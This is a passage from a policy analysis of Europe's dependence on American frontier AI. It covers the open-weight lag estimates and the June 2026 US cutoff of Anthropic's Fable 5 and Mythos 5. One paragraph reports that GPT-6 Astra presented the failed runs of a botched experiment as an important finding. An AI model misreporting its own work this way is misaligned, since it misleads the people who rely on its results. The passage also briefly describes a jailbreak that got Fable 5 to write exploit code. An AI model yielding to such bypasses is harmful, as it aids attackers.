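The EU, Canada and Australia would be the most likely founders. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably, because they depend on the United States for security. Washington could also refuse to sell the chips. To prevent this, the members would threaten to withhold ASML's machines and other supplies that Nvidia can't do without, hoping that Nvidia would then lobby on the members' behalf. The first model might come within months of the first data centres opening and be a few months behind the frontier. Reaching the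 frontier might take two years.

Leicht insists on the frontier because he thinks a model that follows a few months behind is the wrong tool whether or not Washington restricts access to the best models. If it does, others can't copy models they can't see, and the follower falls further behind. If it doesn't, importing is cheaper. This argument leaves out the case in which access is normally open but occasionally fails. A follower is then useful as a backup, and Leicht himself recommended one for that purpose in *Import Imperatives*.

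He doesn't expect governments to build the model. He told Reed that each six months of delay would add around $100 billion to the price, and that political awareness runs months behind. He still advises importing, adopting quickly and becoming hard to replace in areas such as manufacturing. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, called the essay the best thing written on the subject but worried that it would be used to justify doing nothing.

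### Caffarra's reply

The economist Cristina Caffarra thinks the discussion starts from a mistake about how much Europe needs American models. She partly agrees with her opponents, though. In *Magical thinking won't make Europe an AI power*, she called it a promising idea to combine Europe's engineering skills and industrial data with smaller, specialised models. By the autumn, Leicht had also come to support industrial AI, but with American labs supplying the models and European manufacturers supplying the data and expertise.

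Caffarra attacked that version in October in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) and repeated the argument for a wider audience in November in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026). She points out that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have narrowed the gap with the best American models and are already used by European companies. She agrees that Europe needs more computing power but sees no reason why American cloud companies should be the ones to build it.

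Caffarra's main argument is that adoption would weaken a manufacturer's bargaining position. A model built into its systems would have access to its processes, trade secrets, prices, margins and correspondence, and would run on an American company's computers. The manufacturer could choose among suppliers at first, but once it had rebuilt its operations around one of them, leaving would be expensive and the supplier could demand a larger share of the profits. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Leicht relies on contracts and mutual need to prevent it. Caffarra answers that contracts rarely survive a change in circumstances, and that Europe has already been through this with app stores. Developers believed the stores needed them and would treat them fairly, but they had little bargaining power because there were two stores and two million apps.

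The comparison is strong for firms that entrust their model, data and computing to a single supplier. It is weaker for a firm that controls its own data and connecting software and can try a different model next month. Caffarra's own evidence supports this, because good open-weight models give such a firm an alternative. But if frontier models are as hard to do without as Leicht believes, their owners have most of the bargaining power and little apparent reason to share the gains with German toolmakers, which weakens his argument.

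In *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, Juijn told Science|Business that the EU's AI Act assumes American companies will not want to lose European customers. But if computing power becomes very scarce, he said, those companies will be able to sell everything they have elsewhere. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* adds that fears of distillation and misuse give American labs and officials reasons to favour buyers at home.

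von Thun, in *What Europe 2031 gets wrong*, doubts that hosting American data centres would help, since their owners will put orders from the White House ahead of European rules. That objection applies to the scenario's plan to keep partly American infrastructure under European jurisdiction. It leaves the idea of a coalition untouched, and von Thun supports one.

### What evidence could settle

Much of this dispute is about facts. Leicht thinks open-weight models usually lag a generation behind, and that this gap will decide who wins contracts. Caffarra thinks the gap is already small. A manufacturer could help settle the question by giving both kinds of model the same month of work and comparing the cost, the errors and the time staff spent correcting them. It could also replace its supplier's model for a week and see what broke, to find out how locked in it was. Whether American suppliers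 will keep selling is harder to test, because it depends on decisions that Washington hasn't made.

Better evidence wouldn't end the dispute, because the two sides also want different things. Leicht would rather Europe depended on America than on China, and would accept considerable dependence in exchange for growth. Caffarra wants Europeans to own the infrastructure and keep the profits, even if that means building it themselves. Making it easier to dismiss workers would help companies adopt AI, but it would harm those who lose their jobs, and comparing models can't show whether that is fair.

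Frederike Kaltheuner, in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, argues that Europe can go wrong in two ways: by ignoring a real danger, or by committing itself to fighting one that doesn't exist. The scenario dramatises only the first. If Europe gives American companies land, cheap energy and its factories' data in exchange for access to their models, and that access turns out to be easy to get, it can't easily take them back. If it waits and the danger is real, it may have little left to bargain with. European-owned computing capacity, staff who can use AI well and software that works with several models would be useful whether Leicht or Caffarra is right about the frontier. *The AI Storm*, published in November 2026 by CSDS, a research centre in Brussels, similarly advises Europe to put its industrial strengths first while continuing to invest in every layer of the AI stack. Europe would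 still have to decide how much to spend on each, and Brookings points out that China is already strong in robotics and industrial automation.

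## How large the leading models' advantage is, and whether benchmarks show it

Leicht and Caffarra give Europe opposite advice partly because they disagree about how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The case for capability leadership also depends on the size of this gap. Most estimates from late 2026 put the gap at three to nine months, and much of the spread comes from people comparing different things.

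### Working out a lag

Suppose a closed lab releases four models in a year and an open-weight lab releases one in December, with these invented scores:

| Model | Short coding questions | Long projects |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, May | 60 | 30 |
| Closed, July | 66 | 38 |
| Closed, September | 72 | 50 |
| Closed, December | 80 | 65 |
| Open-weight, December | 72 | 30 |

The open-weight model is three months behind on short questions, where it matches the closed model from September, and seven months behind on long projects, where it matches the one from May.

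Britain's AI Security Institute found almost the same split in a real model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese firm Zhipu AI released in June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 narrow hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, but in simulated attacks on whole networks it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The main simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

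Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't retry, it will finish 32 steps in about 72% of attempts. At 95% per step, it will finish in about 19%. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. It considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

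The measured gap also depends on the date used for the comparison. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese firm Moonshot, was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because 29 more days had passed. But Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A comparison of China with the United States could fairly use that date, which gives a gap of 52 days.

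Under Raschka's rule, a small change in score can also change the lag a lot. If the open-weight model in the invented table had scored 73 on short questions instead of 72, the first closed model to match it would have been December's. The open-weight model's lag would have dropped from three months to zero, although it was still seven points behind.

The same lag in months can represent different amounts of progress. On 3 December, Kimi was about three months behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about three months behind Kimi. But Kimi trailed the top closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, by 31 points and led Ergo by only 14. This seems to be because the frontier moved faster in the autumn than in the summer.

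Epoch AI recalculates its index many times from random samples of the benchmark results to allow for errors in the scores. It treats an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this lenient rule, the best open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. They were six months behind if catching up required a higher score outright. The average gap in points was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

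### The estimates side by side

People in Washington more often compare the two countries. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told a Harvard audience in October that the American lead was about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on technological competition, agreed that the United States was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". In November the writer Dan Wang put the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Nobody can check these informed judgements the way they can check Raschka's arithmetic.

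Two other estimates concern hacking ability. Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, used Epoch AI's cyber index to compare GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, with closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found Kimi K3, Moonshot's model from July, "significantly below" the best American models but gave no lag in months. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), interpreted the results as a lag of about six months.

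| Source | Date in 2026 | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | Best open-weight and best released closed models, general index | 93 days |
| Wang, in Freedom Frequency | November | Chinese and American labs | 6–9 months |
| Barry | October | Best open-weight and closed models, cyber tests | 6–7 months |
| Sullivan, in The Harvard Crimson | October | China and the United States at the frontier | About 6 months |
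| UK AISI and CAISI | July | Kimi K3 and the best American models, cyber tests | None given; about 6 months in McGuire's reading |

A good part of the spread comes from the choice of test. When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July, the model was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, about half the lag McGuire estimated from the cyber tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a long lag, about seven months, on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, in which the top score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

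Comparing open with closed models is also different from comparing China with the United States. The two comparisons overlap because the best open-weight models are Chinese. But Alibaba keeps some of its models closed, and Amazon's Ergo is American. If only open-weight models counted, China would be about three months ahead.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

UK AISI and CAISI tested whether Kimi K3 could build attacks using 41 recent flaws in a component of Google's Chrome browser. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never built the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

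In the 32-step network attack that AISI had used on GLM-5.2, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished one attempt in ten, while the two most reliable American models finished six and seven in ten. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real attacks would be harder for all these models.

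The institutes call these results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and K3's overall cyber score comes from the Chrome flaws alone. The institutes also turned off the safeguards on the American models, so the comparison reflects the capabilities American labs have, which are greater than what an ordinary customer can get from them.

Just after a large jump in ability at the frontier, a model can be only a few months behind and still be significantly less capable. CAISI called GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, and AISI put it four to seven months behind. These assessments can both be right because two American models released in April, two months before GLM-5.2, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. Those models were Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

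Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. In October The Next Web reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on a hacking test on which K3 had scored 33%, even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training. The July assessment documented one model carefully, but it was a poor guide to what Chinese labs could do by the autumn.

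### What benchmarks miss

SWE-bench Verified was once among the best-known tests of programming ability. Models had to fix real bugs in public software projects, and automatic checks decided whether the fixes worked. In February 2026 OpenAI said the test had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Prior exposure to the problems raises scores and faulty checks lower them, so a model a few points ahead could be the worse programmer.

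A lab can also train its models to do well on a particular test, which is harder when the questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks, and warns that its own estimate of a four-month gap may therefore be too low. Other estimates that rely on public tests could be too low for the same reason.

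Epoch AI tested models more realistically by giving them its own employees' work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. That still counts as failure, since a manager would have sent every piece of work back. GPT-6 Astra set up one experiment so badly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

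A month later the two companies' newer models were far apart. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two nearly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. No model met the employee standard on any task. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's models did not improve at this work between them. Yet *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points over its predecessor on that index.

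Fable's 17-point lead on Epoch AI's tasks doesn't show that it is 17 points better at work in general, because those tasks reflect what the staff of one small research organisation do. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first. They chose fields in which they expect the best models to matter most, so their result doesn't show which model is best at ordinary office work either.

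Even on standard benchmarks, the leader often changes with the subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Fable led 167 to 164 in software engineering. In November Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first overall, but GPT-6.2 Astra beat it on tests of robotics, 3D design and scientific research workflows.

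A national ranking built on such scores can show which country's companies have released the best general models. In all the estimates in the table, those companies are American. If the tests stay the same, the ranking can also show whether the gap is growing. But it can't reliably put two close models in order, or show that the leading country is ahead in a particular skill its army needs. It also uses one company's best model to represent the whole country, but a country's capability depends partly on how many copies its chips can run and who is allowed to use them.

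### How much distillation explains

The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026, three American security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common and isn't itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In November, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that one American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

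McGuire thinks Chinese labs can use distillation to avoid much of the expense of training, but that they still need a great deal of compute for the rest and to serve their models to customers. He reports a White House statement that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand as well as on data taken from American labs. As further evidence of distillation, McGuire notes that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and writes a lot like Claude Fable. But the internet contains a lot of text written by Claude, and K3 could have picked up some of those habits there without Moonshot querying Claude.

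Distillation might also explain where Chinese models are weak. The Decoder suggests it as a reason for K3's poor results in building cyberattacks. American companies block most requests for help with hacking, so there would be fewer good answers to copy. If so, a distilled model would come closest to the frontier in subjects where American companies block few requests.

GLM-5.3 offers a rough test of the official's claim. Zhipu would have found it hard to distil Mythos Preview, because few outsiders could use it, yet GLM-5.3 had similar hacking abilities within about five months. That suggests a Chinese lab can reach the frontier in hacking without copying the model that got there first. The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April and Zhipu could have learned from that model.

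Labs can also learn from one another without breaking anyone's terms of service, by reading published methods and by studying or building on open weights. When Moonshot or Zhipu releases a model, the other Chinese labs can learn from it quickly, though American labs can too.

### Compute and unreleased models

Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China and that the gap is widening. Späth's figures imply a ratio of 5 to 1. Sullivan said that China makes only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40%. If that means 40% of what Nvidia supplies, the American advantage is only 2.5 to 1.

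Sullivan counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or smuggle in, which probably accounts for much of the difference. It affects how much is left for distillation to explain. Suppose the leader's training compute quadruples every year, the follower always has the same fraction of it, and nothing else matters. A follower with a quarter of the compute would be exactly one year behind, because it would have what the leader had a year ago. For other ratios:

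lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth)

With fourfold yearly growth, Wang's ratio of 7 implies a lag of about 17 months, and Sullivan's 2.5 implies about 8. Most estimates of the actual lag are between three and nine months, so distillation, shared research and good engineering would have to explain a large difference under Wang's ratio but a much smaller one under Sullivan's. If Sullivan's ratio is correct, Anthropic would be right that leaks keep Chinese labs close, but the most important leak would be of chips.

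The fourfold growth is an assumption, and faster growth would shorten both lags. National totals are also a crude guide to what one lab can use for training, since several labs share the compute and much of it is used to serve customers. The calculation therefore can't show who is right about distillation, and it shows that settling the question requires a better count of China's chips.

Wang points out that American labs also earn far more than Chinese labs and attract researchers from China with higher pay and more compute. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run gap between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, and that closed labs may gain an advantage by training directly on their users' feedback.

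China's main advantage is electricity. It has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, about ten times as much as the United States. Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run if it could solve its chip shortage. Wang is now more doubtful, and expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones.

Published lags also leave out models that companies have not released. If an American lab tests a model for three months before release and a Chinese lab tests one for a month, a published lag of three months means an actual lag of five. Raschka and Epoch AI warn that private models may be ahead of public ones. As AI takes over more AI research, the private lead could matter more than the public one, and outsiders have no good way to measure it.

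### What would count as evidence

So far, whether the lag is growing or shrinking depends on the measure. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months in early 2026. On AISI's cyber tests, the lag shrank from 6–10 months for models released during most of 2025 to 4–7 months in June 2026. Barry's estimate of six to seven months in October is near the top of AISI's June range but uses a different index.

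Individual releases don't show a steady trend either. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. But *How far behind are open models?* found that the overall gap was smallest around the time of DeepSeek-R1.

To support their view, people who put capability leadership first would need to show the lag growing over several rounds of releases by both sides. One big American release wouldn't be enough, since every new frontier model widens the gap until the followers respond. The lag should also grow on private tests, and in points as well as months. Growth after a successful effort to stop smuggling or distillation would be especially good evidence, because that is what Anthropic's argument implies. The licensing rules of November 2026 might provide such a test, once Chinese labs have trained new models under them.

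If the lag stayed at three to seven months while the compute gap kept widening, it would mean that Chinese labs could keep finding substitutes for chips, and that controls were delaying those labs less than supporters of the controls hope. A slightly longer lag would do little harm to a country that wants a reserve model of its own. That country would lose more if Chinese labs caught up and then stopped publishing their weights.

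## What happened when access to AI was withheld

A customer in Paris or Seoul can normally use the best American models soon after they come out, no matter how far French or Korean models lag behind. The danger of losing that access was mostly theoretical until June 2026, when the US government cut off access to two of Anthropic's models.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic chose to restrict access to its strongest hacking model before any government told it to. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, recalls that foreign diplomats were frustrated because only American organisations could take part at first. About eight weeks later, on 2 June, the company added about 150 organisations based in more than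 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anyone could use Fable, because it had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected cyber defenders.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Lutnick forbade it to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

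Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An internet address shows roughly where users are but not their nationality. Many requests also don't come from a logged-in person. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points to sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents that send requests automatically, sometimes for foreign staff.

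Customers could still use all of Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, its latest general model until that week. The order also left out the older Mythos Preview. Two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, confirmed that they still had it, but Anthropic told the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, that it would no longer get the access it had been promised, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. If the order really didn't cover the preview, Anthropic was more cautious with ENISA than it had to be.

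On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 organisations, all American (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time" (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government on extending Mythos 5 to its international partners.

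### The reason for the order

Lutnick gave no reason in his letter. Officials told Anthropic that they knew of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic later tried the same exercise on other models, and all of them could write that code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in finding this, but *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved also came to see the document behind the alarm as misleading.

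The administration says Anthropic failed to take the warning seriously. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He gave no details of that evaluation, so outsiders can't tell whether the danger justified the order.

Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so Fable was slightly less useful to customers when it came back.

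### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

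The letter cited two legal provisions. One lets the government put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

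It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as receiving an export, because the weights never leave the company's computers. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power.

The department's best argument would be that access makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing access to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

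An American company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and Lutnick lifted it a week later. The order's weak legal basis did not help foreign customers in the meantime, because Anthropic complied before objecting.

Christakis thinks the legal tool also explains why the order singled out foreigners. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone, including Americans. When that failed, they had no obvious law for banning Americans from using an American product at home, so they used one that applies to foreigners. If so, Europe was not the target. That seems right about the original order, but the partial restoration of access on 26 June did follow national lines. Approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back, while Anthropic's partners in allied countries were still waiting for it when Lutnick lifted the order.

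### The limits on GPT-5.6

On the day of that partial return, OpenAI held back most of the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, releasing the new models first to a "small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown, which describes the launch without naming OpenAI, quotes the company's assurance that this was a "short-term step" and that wider release would follow within weeks. According to Axios, OpenAI complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable.

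No order forced OpenAI to wait. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme that lets developers show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and agree on trusted partners for early access. But Kessler told the committee that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't use the scheme. After what had happened to Anthropic, companies had good reason to take a government request seriously.

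The government also wanted limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which suggests that any model with strong hacking abilities could attract them, whoever makes it. Some observers saw the June order as punishment for Anthropic, which had been feuding with the administration since the winter. If they were right, customers of other American companies had little to fear.

### What allies said and what they changed

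European politicians reacted immediately. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports similar alarm among British, Finnish and German politicians. The European Commission said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said the ban showed the danger of relying too heavily on certain models.

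Much of the spending that appeared alongside these statements came from earlier decisions. On 3 June, the European Commission had proposed its technological sovereignty package, which aims for 422 billion euros of investment over ten years. It had not confirmed where the money would come from, and under its proposals only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European sovereignty. On 4 June, Canada announced its plan to buy stakes in promising AI companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada to Provide Funding, Buy Equity Stakes in AI Startups* (2026).

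France came closest to changing suppliers. On 16 June its prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that civil servants would get a tool based on Mistral's models, and that the domestic intelligence agency had chosen the French firm ChapsVision to replace the American company Palantir. Lecornu cited the Anthropic cutoff as a reason, but governments don't usually choose an intelligence contractor in four days, so the order probably influenced the announcement more than the choice. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* (Bergen and Nussbaum) reported that, according to Palantir, its contract had been renewed in late 2025 for several years and remained fully in effect.

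Some businesses had also begun to diversify before the restrictions. In *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, Marchandon reports that executives from Siemens, Renault and Orange told Reuters they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models, and that the restrictions were speeding this up. The Canadian developer Cohere reported a "huge" number of enquiries, though these may not lead to contracts.

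In July, Mistral, the company that European politicians most wanted to support, signed a multi-billion-dollar agreement with Microsoft to add computing capacity in Europe. The new capacity will use Nvidia chips (Patience, 2026, *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties*). The deal may give European customers more choice of models, but the capacity will still depend on American suppliers.

It may be too soon to judge the reaction by contracts. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how American intelligence agencies collected data from internet companies, and remembers foreign customers looking for alternatives to American technology. The distrust lasted long after the Obama administration changed its rules, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. Despite this distrust, Europe still buys most of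 its cloud computing from American companies.

Researchers disagreed about what Europe should do next. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own capable models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't compete with models like Fable 5, and preferred to secure access through contracts backed by trade threats. A contract alone wouldn't have helped in June, but a trade threat might have, because it would have targeted the government that gave the order.

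### When a company refuses its own government

The United States also has reasons to worry about control over AI. In February 2026, American planners used Claude to help select targets in Iran. That same month, the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing over what the military could do with it. The Pentagon wanted to use AI "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

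President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which required the armed forces to stop using its models and barred defence contractors from using them in government work (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that OpenAI stepped in within hours. By May the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies to put advanced AI on its classified networks.

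Anthropic challenged the government in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation, which was made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

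The government argued in court, much as European politicians had in June, that a state can't fully rely on a model if somebody else decides what the model will do. The Pentagon was in a much better position to act on this concern because it could turn to several other frontier developers under American law and could punish the one that refused.

Anthropic refused to sell without conditions, and the government then ended the relationship, but Anthropic did not switch off a system in the middle of an operation. Satellite services offer a closer precedent for a wartime refusal. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships lost their connection and washed ashore because Elon Musk had decided not to activate Starlink near Crimea. Gupta also says that the imaging company Planet Labs indefinitely restricted pictures of Iran and the war zone at the White House's request. Neither company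 sold AI models, but armies depended on both in much the same way.

### Strikes on data centres

Access can also fail without a decision by the supplier or its government. Iran's drone attacks on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 were the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure, according to Gupta. The same month, Iran named 18 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, as legitimate targets for contributing to the American war effort.

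Gupta considers that claim arguable under the laws of war, which allow attacks on objects that make an effective contribution to military action. The same data centre may hold a bank's records and run an army's targeting software. Gupta wants companies to separate military and civilian systems physically and legally, so that the civilian ones can keep their protection. This would work only if attackers knew which buildings were civilian and chose to spare them.

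The strikes add a risk for countries that host American data centres, even if Washington remains friendly. Their hospitals and banks can lose service because of a war between the United States and someone else. Keeping backup copies of data in several countries is safer against drones than relying on a single national data centre, but it exposes the data to more foreign governments.

### How much one cutoff can show

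In June, the US government showed that it would withdraw a commercial model from its allies. It did so with one letter, gave no public warning and consulted no ally. Kessler told Congress that such letters don't require formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments, so the government could do it again just as easily.

How often access will be cut off is much harder to estimate. If cutoffs came at random and at a steady rate, a single one in the four years since ChatGPT's release would be consistent with anything from one every nine months to one every 160 years (95% confidence interval). The steady rate is also doubtful, because before 2026 models were not as good at hacking and officials had not tried treating access to a model as an export.

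Those changes make further restrictions likely, though the restrictions may be milder. Under the June executive order, officials can raise concerns before a model is released, as they did with GPT-5.6. Delaying a release does less harm than withdrawing a model, because nobody has built anything on an unreleased model. Suppliers could also restrict access in ways that are hard to notice and so would go uncounted. Gupta describes a "soft kill switch", in which a provider slows its service or quietly lowers a model's accuracy.

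The episode is weaker evidence about harm. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days when they lost access, so few can have depended on it, and they could go back to the model they had used the week before. Axios reported that the loss set back allies' cyber defences but gave no measure of the damage. Eighteen days without the two newest American models can't show how much harm it would do to lose all of them for six months during a trade war.

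The cutoff was probably short partly because it hurt Americans as well. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote while the models were down that the administration wanted Fable back in general release "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ (2026). That pressure would have been weaker if Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners. Greenberg Traurig already advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals, and the list of 26 June showed that the government could restore access one organisation at a time. As AI companies get better at identifying their users, Washington will find it easier to cut off foreigners without inconveniencing Americans, and will have less reason to restore access quickly.

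## What a country loses by working without the best models

If Washington does find it easier to cut off foreigners, what they lose will depend on what other models they can run. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment use the term "frontier premium" for the gap in performance between the best models and open-weight or other cheap alternatives. The larger the premium, the more performance a country gives up by insisting on control of its own AI, and the more it matters who makes the best model.

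The advantage of using the best model varies by task. A model may answer a taxpayer's letter as well as one released a few months later, yet fail completely at breaking into a network.

Most research on the value of AI doesn't measure how much the best model adds over a cheaper one. Suppose an office handles 100 cases a week without AI, 150 with a cheap model and 155 with the best one. A study comparing the best model with no AI would show a 55% gain, but the office would lose only 3% of its output by switching to the cheap model. If the office handled only 105 cases with the cheap model, the study would show the same gain, but switching would reduce output by almost a third.

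### Four possible worlds

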